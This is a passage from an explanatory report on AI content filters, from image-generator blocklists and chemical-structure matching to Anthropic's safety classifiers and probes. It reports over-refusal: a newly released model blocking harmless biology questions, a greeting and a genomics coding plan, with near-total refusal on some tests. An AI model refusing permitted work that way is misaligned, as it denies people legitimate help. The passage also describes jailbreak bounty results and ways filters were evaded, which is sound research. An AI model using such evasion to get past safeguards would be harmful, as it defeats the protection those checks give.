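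An embedding places similar meanings close together. The neighbours of "murder" include "killing" and "stabbing", which the filter's maker probably wants to block too. But a person's neighbours are mostly other people. A filter with an entry for Tchaikovsky might wrongly block Rimsky-Korsakov, a Russian composer of the same period, or the dancers in *Swan Lake*. An entry for a president might also block pictures of the vice-president. A filter that used edit distance would not make these mistakes, because the names are spelled so differently.

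A blocklist entry in Latent Guard can also match many prompts about neighbouring concepts. Liu and colleagues removed 90% of the entries at random and retested the system on prompts about all the original concepts. For concepts seen in training, accuracy on prompts with the original listed word fell only from 87% to 81%. If each remaining entry had matched only its own concept, the system would have caught about a tenth of the unsafe prompts, and accuracy could not have been much above 55%. To reach 81%, it must have caught at least 62% of them, so most of the prompts it caught were about concepts no longer on the list.

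Some of the removed entries probably had near-synonyms that remained. The training may also have taught the layer a general difference between safe and unsafe text, which Liu and colleagues noticed when they plotted the embeddings. Spillover was weaker for the new concepts, where accuracy fell from 87% to 62%. Spillover helps a company that wants to stop violent pictures, but it would make a company that wants to protect a single politician refuse requests about the politician's colleagues too.

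Better training might reduce these errors. The system learned to distinguish concepts to some extent, since in a separate test the concept closest to an unsafe prompt was the correct one 93% of the time. But the counterexamples in training were cheerful rewrites and prompts about other concepts in the batch. To tell one composer from another, the layer would probably need many examples of very similar people.

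### Later filters for image models

In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested Latent Guard in October 2026 on five image generators, including the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image. They used eight sets of prompts for nudity or violence, many of them designed to get past filters. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then measured recall, the share of unsafe prompts it caught. On two of the generators, they also tested 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones.

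| Method | Recall at 5% false alarms | False alarms on near-miss prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier for sexual content | 25% | 38% |
| GuardT2I | 40–42% | 26–33% |
| Latent Guard | 40–43% | 14–16% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 92–96% | 5–8% |

GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into readable text. Li and colleagues' own method works after the generator has started making the picture. Many generators run each step twice, once with the prompt and once without, and use the difference to steer the picture towards the prompt. The method records this difference inside the model at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and passes a summary to a simple classifier, much like the probes used on language models. If the classifier raises an alert, the generator stops, which saves 61% to 72% of the time a full picture would take.

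Latent Guard's recall of about 40% in Li and colleagues' test is not directly comparable to the accuracy of over 80% that Liu and colleagues originally reported. Liu and colleagues chose a threshold for overall accuracy, while Li and colleagues limited false alarms and used different prompts. Even a 5% limit on false alarms is loose for a name rule, and Li and colleagues' 300 harmless prompts are too few to test a much stricter one.

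The new method also lacks Latent Guard's main convenience, because it needs a separate classifier for each concept on each generator, trained on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones. A company protecting 1,000 people would have to train 1,000 classifiers for every generator it runs. Nobody has shown that the method works for individuals.

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that in Stable Diffusion, the embedding of the marker at the end of a prompt summarises the whole text and differs between harmless prompts and attacks. Its defence combines a classifier that uses this embedding with a search for a safe version of the prompt, and it kept the success rate of attacks to at most 5.48%. SafeGuider returns a modified picture instead of refusing, so a false alarm would give the user a subtly wrong image, as DALL·E 3's rewriting did.

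In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise filters like Latent Guard for comparing a prompt with one concept at a time, because an attacker only has to push each similarity just below the threshold. Their system checks whether the prompt is more similar to sets of harmful or harmless examples. In principle this could also help with rules about individuals, because a request about a vice-president may be fairly close to the president's entry but even closer to harmless requests about other politicians. However, they designed the system for sexual and violent content.

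### A test with cartoon characters

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Alibaba, comes closest to testing a list of names. The researchers chose five fictional characters to block: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. Their test set has about 500 prompts for each, in English and Chinese, and thousands of others that do not ask for any of the five. The harmless prompts include near neighbours, which CoPro lacks: companions of the blocked characters, such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star, and lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal that resembles Doraemon.

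Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the text embeddings of five recent image models. Depending on the model, it caught 99.3% to 99.9% of the requests for blocked characters and assigned the correct one of eight labels to 98.2% to 98.8% of all 10,000 prompts. The labels distinguish the five blocked characters from their companions and from other copyrighted characters, so the classifier learned more than a general resemblance to cartoons.

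Only about 120 to 190 prompts received the wrong label, but many of those could be companions or lookalikes. Wang and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate for either group. Their false-alarm rate on harmless prompts, between 3.8% and 6.6%, also covers sexual and violent content.

These image models use large language models as text encoders, and those probably contain far more information about names than Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. But an ordinary multilingual text classifier, trained separately from the image models, labelled the characters correctly in 97.2% of cases. Training on examples of each character and its neighbours may matter more than which embeddings the classifier uses.

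The classifier has a fixed set of labels, so adding a sixth character would require new examples and retraining. Latent Guard avoids this step, but it has not been shown to have comparable precision on near neighbours. The list of five world-famous characters is also an easy one. Only Elsa has a common first name, and the benchmark has no category for requests about real women called Elsa.

When a request names a blocked character, InGuard changes the prompt's embeddings to remove the character instead of refusing outright, then checks the partly generated image. Across all three kinds of content, the full system blocked or altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of prompt and image filters. Both designs prevented unsafe images in at least 97% of all requests.

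### Real names and near-identical invented ones

For real people, researchers can at least test whether an image model treats a famous name differently from a similar-looking one. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 1,269 public figures, from Shakira to people whose Wikipedia pages have very few readers. They paired each name with an invented one that differs by as few letters as possible, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. For every name, they had four image models draw four faces.

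If a model has learned a person's face, the four pictures should resemble each other and differ from the faces it generates for other names. Alper and colleagues combined these two measures into a score. A randomly chosen real name scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. For the more famous half of the names, the figure rose to between 84% and 95%. For the least famous tenth, it was between 41% and 56%, which is about chance level.

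The image models thus often distinguish a celebrity from a stranger with an almost identical name, which string matching does badly. A filter that used what the generator has learned might avoid some false alarms involving famous people. It would have little information about a private person, but the generator would also be unlikely to have learned that person's face.

The results do not show that misspelled names are harmless, because Alper and colleagues changed every part of each name, which few typing errors do. They tested the pictures, not a filter, and their method does not account for people with exactly the same name, such as the basketball player and the machine-learning researcher both named Michael Jordan.

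## Dangerous substances: one compound, many names

Software cannot work out who a person is from a name alone, but it can identify a chemical compound by its structure, meaning which atoms it contains and how they are joined. Two names that lead to the same structure refer to the same compound, however different they look. A blocklist of substances can therefore hold structures instead of spellings, as long as software can convert the words in a request into a structure.

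The painkiller that the British call paracetamol is known to Americans as acetaminophen. Both names are contractions of longer chemical names for the same substance, yet the edit distance between them is 9. The edit distance between "paracetamol" and "piracetam", a different medicine that doctors prescribe for sudden muscle jerks, is only 3. A rule loose enough to link the painkiller's two names by spelling would also link it to many unrelated medicines.

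| Kind of identifier | Paracetamol | How software gets to the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | paracetamol, acetaminophen | Looks it up |
| Trade name | Panadol, Tylenol | Looks it up |
| CAS registry number | 103-90-2 | Looks it up |
| Systematic (IUPAC) name | N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide | Works it out from the naming rules |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` | Works it out |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C8H9NO2/c1-6(10)9-7-2-4-8(11)5-3-7/h2-5,11H,1H3,(H,9,10)` | Works it out |

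The last three are systematic identifiers, which follow from the structure by fixed rules. IUPAC, the international chemists' union, sets the rules for systematic names. A SMILES string lists a molecule's atoms along a path through the structure. C is carbon, "=O" is an oxygen attached by a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and the two 1s mark where a ring closes. The path can start at any atom, so `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` is also paracetamol. Software can convert both strings to one standard form, which no table of characters can do for Tchaikovsky and Tschaikowski. InChI avoids the problem by giving each structure a single string, which everyone generates with the same open-source program.

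No calculation leads from "Panadol" to a molecule, however. For trade names, common names and registry numbers, a structure-based rule depends on somebody's database.

### How reliable the databases are

Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues tested how far such lookups can be trusted in *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (2015). They collected names, registry numbers and codes from eight chemical databases and called an identifier ambiguous if it led to more than one structure. The share of ambiguous identifiers within a single database ranged from 0.1% to 15.2%, with a median of 2.5%. When they compared databases in pairs, it ranged from 17.7% to 60.2% of the identifiers found in both, with a median of 40.3%.

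Some of the conflicts behind the 40% figure concern stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space, rather than unrelated substances. The antidepressant citalopram, for example, is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and escitalopram, a separate medicine, contains only one of them. A database that leaves out the spatial details will record the same structure for both. When Akhondi and colleagues ignored stereochemistry everywhere, the median ambiguity between databases fell to 25.4%. Removing small fragments, such as the part that turns a compound into a salt, had a smaller effect.

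Chemical identifiers can be ambiguous between databases even when each database is carefully edited. DrugBank, a database of medicines, and a manually validated part of the ChemSpider database each contained very few ambiguous identifiers, but 45.2% of the identifiers they shared were ambiguous between them. A company's choice of database could therefore change which requests its refusal rule blocks.

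Some names are ambiguous because they describe a class. In the Human Metabolome Database (HMDB), which covers substances found in the body, "triglyceride" led to about 14,000 compounds. Other names are too short to be safe on a blocklist. The recorded names of the antibiotic ampicillin include "AMP", which is also the usual abbreviation for a molecule found in every living cell, and "AP", which most readers would take to mean a news agency. Adding every recorded name to a blocklist would catch more mentions of ampicillin but also cause many false alarms.

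Systematic identifiers should be safer because they are derived from the compound's structure. *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Kors and Muresan, 2012) tested this by converting each database's identifiers into InChI strings and comparing each string with the one for the structure stored in the same record. The table shows how often the two strings matched in four databases, and the share of systematic names that the software could convert.

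| Database | InChI agrees | SMILES agrees | Systematic name agrees | Systematic names converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugBank | 98.2% | 98.5% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| PubChem (a selection) | 97.7% | 97.8% | 87.2% | 92.6% |
| ChEBI | 96.5% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| HMDB | 89.3% | 37.2% | 55.7% | 38.1% |

The agreement figures leave out names that the software could not convert. In HMDB, the software converted only about a fifth of the systematic names to the stored structure. It had particular trouble with steroids and carbohydrates, and a second program converted only slightly more names. Stereochemistry again caused much of the disagreement. Ignoring it raised agreement for HMDB's SMILES strings from 37.2% to 98.3%.

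A structure-based rule that ignores stereochemistry would therefore miss fewer compounds, though it would treat citalopram and escitalopram as one substance. This error is usually acceptable in a filter because the two drugs are closely related, whereas two men called David Mayer share only a name. Both studies are more than ten years old. The databases have changed since then, and the conversion software may have improved.

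### Misspelled medicine names

A lookup also fails if the user misspells the name. Medical researchers have studied this problem in detail because they search social media for reports of side effects, and people often misspell the names of medicines.

*An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* (Sarker and Gonzalez-Hernandez, 2018) describes a program that finds the spellings people really use. The program starts from the correct name and uses embeddings learned from a large collection of text to find words that appear in similar contexts, which excludes words that only look similar. It then discards words whose letters are too different, which removes other medicines, and repeats the search from each word it keeps until it finds nothing new.

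Their test covered 20 medicine names with 574 known misspellings, an average of almost 29 each. The program's F1 was 0.69, so if precision and recall were equal, about three in ten of the spellings it proposed would have been wrong. In a separate trial with cancer-related terms, adding the generated spellings increased the number of tweets found by more than 67%, so the correct spellings alone had found less than 60% of that larger total. Some of the extra tweets may have been about something else.

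Matching by name can produce many false alarms when medicines are a rare subject. *Automatic Extraction of Medication Mentions from Tweets* cites an earlier experiment in which matching against lists of medicine names found 71% of the tweets that mentioned a medicine, but more than 45% of the tweets it retrieved were false alarms. One cause was "propel", a brand of steroid that is a verb in most tweets. Accepting more spellings cannot remove such errors and usually adds to them.

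The best number of wrong letters to allow also varies by medicine. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs* reports 1,442 misspelt forms of 409 medicine names in Portuguese-language medical records. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, a plain edit-distance rule had an F1 of 0.52 when it allowed one wrong letter and 0.94 when it allowed three. For furosemide, a shorter name, the rule had a perfect score when it allowed two wrong letters and a slightly lower one when it allowed three. A method that also compared sounds scored 0.96 and 0.98 on these two medicines. Medical records are an easy setting, though, because a word in them that resembles a medicine's name usually is one.

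*Automatic Identification of Individual Drugs in Death Certificates* generated every spelling one letter away from each medicine's name and kept those that sounded like the original. It left out names of fewer than five letters, because their variants would have been ambiguous, and systematic names, because they would have had too many variants. Tolerating errors in systematic names could also confuse one compound with another. Changing the 4 in paracetamol's systematic name to a 3, for example, moves one group of atoms to a different place on the ring and gives the correct name of a different compound.

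New medicines cause a different kind of error, because a dictionary-based spelling checker flags any name it does not contain, even one spelled correctly. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to distinguish misspellings from correctly spelled new names. They used 69,824 medicine names, split between training and testing, with artificial misspellings. On names absent from the training data, the better model had an F1 of 0.86. On real entries from nursing-home records, such as "Zorfan" for the anti-nausea drug Zofran, the best F1 for unfamiliar names was 0.70. GPT-4o did worse than the trained models on 2,000 of the artificial cases but better by most measures on 200 of the real ones. Performance on artificial errors was a poor predictor of performance on real ones here, and much the same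 could be true of results from Huyut's computer-generated bank customers.

These detectors only show that a word is misspelled. A system using a structure-based rule would still need to identify the intended medicine before it could look up the structure.

### Matching controlled chemicals by structure

Customs officers, most of whom have no scientific training, have to decide whether a chemical named on a shipping document is one that states control because it could be used in weapons. Control lists identify chemicals by name and registry number. According to American University's *Catalyst for Change*, one chemical can have several names, its variants have different registry numbers, and some entries cover a family of related chemicals without listing the members.

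No list of names can fully cover an entry for a whole family of compounds, but software can check such an entry if it describes a structure. Penicillins, for example, share a core of two joined rings and differ in what is attached to it. Software applying a rule on "all penicillins" could look for that core in each molecule. It would recognise ampicillin, or a penicillin first made last week, even if nobody had listed either by name.

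The chemist Stefano Costanzi has spent several years turning this idea into a tool for officials. *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks* (Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues, 2020) added structures to the control lists of three international arrangements. The Stimson Center's *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (2021) proposed software that would take any name or registry number an officer entered, convert it to a structure, and check that structure against the lists. Similar commercial software already existed for regulated medicines.

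Costanzi's group then built a prototype with the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, and a researcher at George Mason University. Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* lists aims including easing the pressure of processing thousands of export declarations a day and helping legitimate trade. A Canadian defence research agency tested the prototype in 2022, according to Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. Costanzi has since written a new program that anyone can use for free on the web. According to American University, the program translates names and other identifiers into structures and compares these with both individual entries and families, instead of searching for an exact text match.

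For a compound with a usable identifier, this should remove most of the variant problem, because every name that leads to the right structure produces the same result. It is less clear how often this works in practice, since American University's announcement gives no rate of misses or false alarms. The findings of Akhondi and colleagues suggest that most errors would occur in the step from name to structure.

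Officials also use a name match differently from a chatbot. Many controlled chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so an officer who finds a match may check for a licence. A chatbot that refused every request mentioning such a chemical would turn away students, factory workers and firefighters.

### Whether language models treat notations alike

Tests on harmless compounds suggest that using a language model instead of the databases to recognise a compound under its various names would be unreliable, at least with the models researchers have tried.

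In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven open-weight models about 896 approved medicines, identifying each by its common name, systematic name or SMILES string. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters, and two had extra training in chemistry. The table gives the range of correct answers across the models for two of the questions.

| Question | Common name | Systematic name | SMILES |
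|---|---|---|---|
| What does this medicine treat? | 22.5–43.5% | 0.1–9.5% | 0.9–3.7% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 57.9–76.7% | 60.8–93.2% | 80.1–94.6% |

The models did far better on questions about a medicine's use when they were given its common name, presumably because people who write about treatments use that name. They did better on questions about the ring when they were given the written-out structure. Neither form let a model use everything it had learned about the compound.

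Failure to recognise the molecule explains only part of this. Given a SMILES string and two common names, one of the chemistry models could pick the correct name in three separate trials for 576 of the medicines. For those medicines, it gave the correct use 42.7% of the time from the name but only 4.0% from the SMILES string. Saadi and Wang also compared the models' internal states for the two forms. They matched each common name to the SMILES string with the closest state, out of 896 candidates, and the match was correct for at most 2.8% of the medicines. By comparison, Gopal and colleagues found the right match for about half of their personal names across two scripts.

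Supplying the common name next to the SMILES string recovered 92% to 99% of the accuracy lost in identifying what the medicine treats. A database can supply that name automatically, whereas the models produced the right name for only 0.1% to 12% of the molecules. Saadi and Wang also trained a model to respond to a SMILES string as if it had also been given the name. This raised the average number of facts it retrieved per medicine from 0.05 to 0.87, close to the 1.01 it retrieved when given the name. But the method needs a separate add-on for every molecule, so a database lookup is much simpler.

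Larger commercial models also have trouble converting between chemical notations. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models turned common names into correct systematic names 44.5% to 78.8% of the time, and into correct SMILES strings 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. These figures come from only a few dozen questions, but chemists with standard software get nearly all of them right.

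Reading a notation seems to be easier for a model than writing one. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to count the bonds between two atoms in a molecule. It was right 92.2% of the time when given a SMILES string, 82.7% with a systematic name, and 98.5% with MolJSON, a new format that lists the atoms and bonds. When GPT-5 had to rewrite a systematic name, it produced the right molecule 71.0% of the time in MolJSON but only 43.7% in SMILES. A model that translates a name incorrectly may therefore still have understood the molecule. The test molecules were new to a public database, and the model had no tools and little time to reason, so its score on a famous medicine would probably be higher.

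Neither of the two established notations, systematic names and SMILES, was better for every task. Systematic names were worse for counting bonds, but GPT-5 succeeded at designing a molecule to a specification 76.3% of the time with them and 64.0% with SMILES. MolJSON beat both, at 95.3%. In a small comparison in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), based on ten written descriptions, systematic names did best, with half the answers correct.

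In *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) asked general-purpose models to predict the products of 300 chemical reactions, once from SMILES strings and once from systematic names. After a correction for chance, the two predictions agreed in at most 1% of cases. But predicting a product is hard, and two wrong answers can differ in many ways, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise a familiar compound. When the researchers trained smaller models to give matching answers, each model's two predictions agreed more often but were no more accurate, and some of the new agreement was on the same wrong answer.

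Scores also depend heavily on the test. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini correctly translated between SMILES and systematic names in only 0.3% of cases. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), the same model wrote acceptable systematic names for about a third of a set of molecules with little reasoning, and for about 80% with more. The second test accepted any name that software could convert back to the right molecule. That rule and a different choice of molecules probably explain much of the gap.

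None of these experiments measured refusals, but they suggest that a company should use ordinary chemistry software to identify the compound and then give the model the result. This is quicker and far more accurate than asking the model to identify the compound itself.

### Where structure matching stops

Structure matching needs an identifier that software can resolve to a chemical structure. A shipping form has a box for the chemical's name, and often another for its registry number. In a chatbot request, software first has to find the name in ordinary prose, correct any misspelling, and decide whether a word like "propel" is being used as a medicine's name or a verb. A trade name may also refer to a mixture, in which case the lookup has to return a list of structures. Lemsip, a British cold remedy, contains paracetamol and other ingredients.

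Many requests contain no identifier. *Automatic Extraction of Medication Mentions from Tweets* notes that people write "my blood pressure med" instead of a name, and many compounds fit that description. Someone may also ask which painkiller is gentle on the stomach. Paracetamol then appears only in the reply, so a rule that checks only requests has no identifier to convert into a chemical structure.

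Even a perfect name match identifies only the compound. A system needs a classifier that assesses what the request is about to distinguish a parent asking about a safe dose of paracetamol from someone who wants to harm another person with it.

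## Classifiers that judge what a request is about

A developer can train a classifier on examples of allowed and forbidden subject matter so that the system answers a parent's question about paracetamol but refuses a poisoner's. Latent Guard also compares meanings, but it needs an entry for each concept. A topic classifier instead learns a boundary between allowed and forbidden content, so it can flag a request as forbidden without the request containing any particular word.

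Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed tests of this approach. It uses such classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Written rules and generated examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of forbidden and permitted content. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

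The published rules on chemical weapons forbid conversations about acquiring, producing or weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They permit school chemistry, laboratory safety and very basic information about chemical weapons, so a pupil who asks why a certain chemical is banned should get an answer even though the question names the chemical.

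The permitted list also includes entries such as "purification of natural gas" and "increasing concentration when working". These share words with the forbidden topics but have nothing to do with weapons, so they presumably train the classifier not to react to the words alone. Adding examples based on the permitted list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless requests more reliably can use a lower threshold for refusal without refusing more of them.

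A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on the two lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates these examples into other languages, paraphrases them and rewrites them in different styles. Each new version keeps the label of the original, so the classifier learns, without anyone having to list the variants, that changing the language or wording does not make a forbidden request acceptable.

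The first system used two classifiers, both language models with extra training. One checked the request. The other checked the answer as Claude wrote it, and after every token estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer, much as ChatGPT's name block did.

The rules still depend on a list in one respect, because the classifier has to identify which chemicals are on Schedule 1. It can learn this from its examples and from the underlying model's earlier training, but models often fail to recognise a compound by its less common names. The results below combine many kinds of request, so they do not show how much recall varies with the name a user chooses.

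### What the first version blocked and what it cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that made Claude answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No method they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was unusable as a product.

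The researchers then trained a less strict version, with a longer list of permitted content and a smaller underlying model. They tested it only on chemical weapons, using computer-generated attacks.

| | Claude alone | Claude with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 14% | over 95% |
| Added refusals in ordinary conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

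The added refusals made up 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or only 19. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

People who ask about chemistry are also refused more often than average. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, Claude itself refused 3.6% of the requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for specialists. False alarms from a topic classifier therefore affect people who work in neighbouring fields, whereas those from a name rule mostly affect namesakes. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors when Sharma and colleagues held recall constant, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble understanding advanced chemistry.

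Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight, one with a method that Anthropic considered universal, meaning it worked reliably across the questions. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service would be, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

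### Cheap probes and a second opinion

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. The first was to replace the separate request and answer classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless until one knows the question. This classifier used 50% more compute than the previous system.

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange but cannot refuse any. When it finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to the larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Anthropic compares this to referring a customer to a manager.

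The third change replaced the small classifier with a probe on Claude's internal activity. For each token, the probe multiplies the numbers in Claude's layers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. Claude already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with open-weight models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one suspicious word would not trigger it.

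The averaging helps because a word in a chemistry answer might be alarming by itself but innocent in its paragraph. Probes are also better suited to topics than to names, because evidence about a topic accumulates over many words, while a personal name may occur only once. Gopal and colleagues' probe missed most of the clearly different aliases.

If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The two make fairly different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

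Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused every request it flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

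| Version | Computing cost, previous system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

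The clearest improvement is that the system needs less compute. Anthropic says the final version uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so on their figures refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. All these rates include any correct refusals, and there is no figure for how many there were.

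The evidence that the final system is harder to attack is also weaker than it appears in the table. If the system had been as vulnerable as the oldest version, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between versions.

Nobody in the reward programme found a universal attack on the version with two classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. All four versions still held up far better than a list of names would against people with thousands of hours to look for gaps. Microsoft Designer's filter failed against forum users who simply tried different words.

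### A term list followed by a classifier

A list of terms can also serve as a first step that takes little compute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one in *Deep Ignorance* to remove text from a language model's training data, so that the model wouldn't learn biology that might help someone make a weapon. This addresses the variant problem differently, because a model that never learned the dangerous details has little to reveal, whatever spelling the user chooses.

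To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics. They kept 6,178 terms, ranging from the names of viruses to broad words such as "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. These made up 91.6% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main collection. The researchers could then use a small classifier to choose which of the remaining documents to remove.

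On test documents, the list had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another that included ordinary web pages. About half its alerts were wrong even in tests where sensitive documents were common, so it would work very badly as a name rule. It works well as a first step because a false alarm only means that the classifier has to read another document.

The order matters because the classifier can cancel an alert from the list but cannot create one. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are dangerous, and the list flags 98% of them and 8% of the others. The classifier then keeps 95% of the correct alerts and 2% of the false ones.

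| | Dangerous documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the list | 980 | 79,920 | 1.2% |
| After the classifier | 931 | about 1,600 | 37% |

Most of the false alarms disappear, but there are 49 more misses. The first step therefore needs high recall, as in Huyut's bank-screening test, and the second needs to remove false alarms without discarding many true cases.

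O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered in different ways. They tested the models for unwanted knowledge with questions about weapons-related biology, and for general knowledge with four standard tests.

| Filter | Unwanted knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

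Both filters removed nearly the same amount of unwanted knowledge. The model trained with the classifier scored two points higher on general knowledge, but that may be chance. The classifier's clearer benefit was that it kept useful documents. In the final stage of training, which used more scientific text, the list alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents, while the list and classifier together removed 5.0%. The classifier restored nearly half of what the list had flagged, even though the researchers had set its threshold very low to avoid misses.

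Building and running both steps took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Classifying every document would have raised this to about 3.5%, if flagged and unflagged documents are equally long. That is manageable for one training run, but a company that checks every chatbot request has to do the extra computing for as long as the service runs.

An Anthropic experiment on filtering training data suggests that a list of names adds little when a developer can run a classifier on every document. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding text about weapons. A small language model with extra training had an F1 of 0.94 on generated test documents. They then added a list of dangerous names that could flag documents on its own, but this did not consistently improve the filter. They suggest that the classifier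 already caught much of the text containing those names.

Their experiment also shows that a good test score can be misleading. A much larger model that followed written instructions had a higher F1 (0.96) than the trained classifier, but using it to double-check the classifier's alerts made the filter worse at reducing dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the generated ones in the test.

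A term list is a riskier first filter for chatbot requests than for training documents. A scientific paper uses many specialist words, so the list can miss one misspelled term and still flag the paper. But a request may contain only one name, and if the list misses that variant, the request never reaches the classifier. A probe avoids this particular weakness because it runs on every request and responds to more than the name.

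### Biology questions and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. When its safety classifiers flag a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Within a day, The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) and other reports described harmless requests that the new model would not answer. The title of Claburn's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026) refers to a user who said that a greeting had been blocked.

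Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, had a more typical experience, which he describes in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026). He wanted to rewrite salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, in another programming language. When he submitted a detailed plan, Fable 5 immediately flagged it and offered to send it to the weaker model. A classifier that responds to the general subject can make this mistake when a programming task involves software for biologists. Software that looked only for the names of dangerous organisms might well have let the plan through.

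Anthropic had warned that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Refusal rates were much higher in some tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. In another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of long practical tasks.

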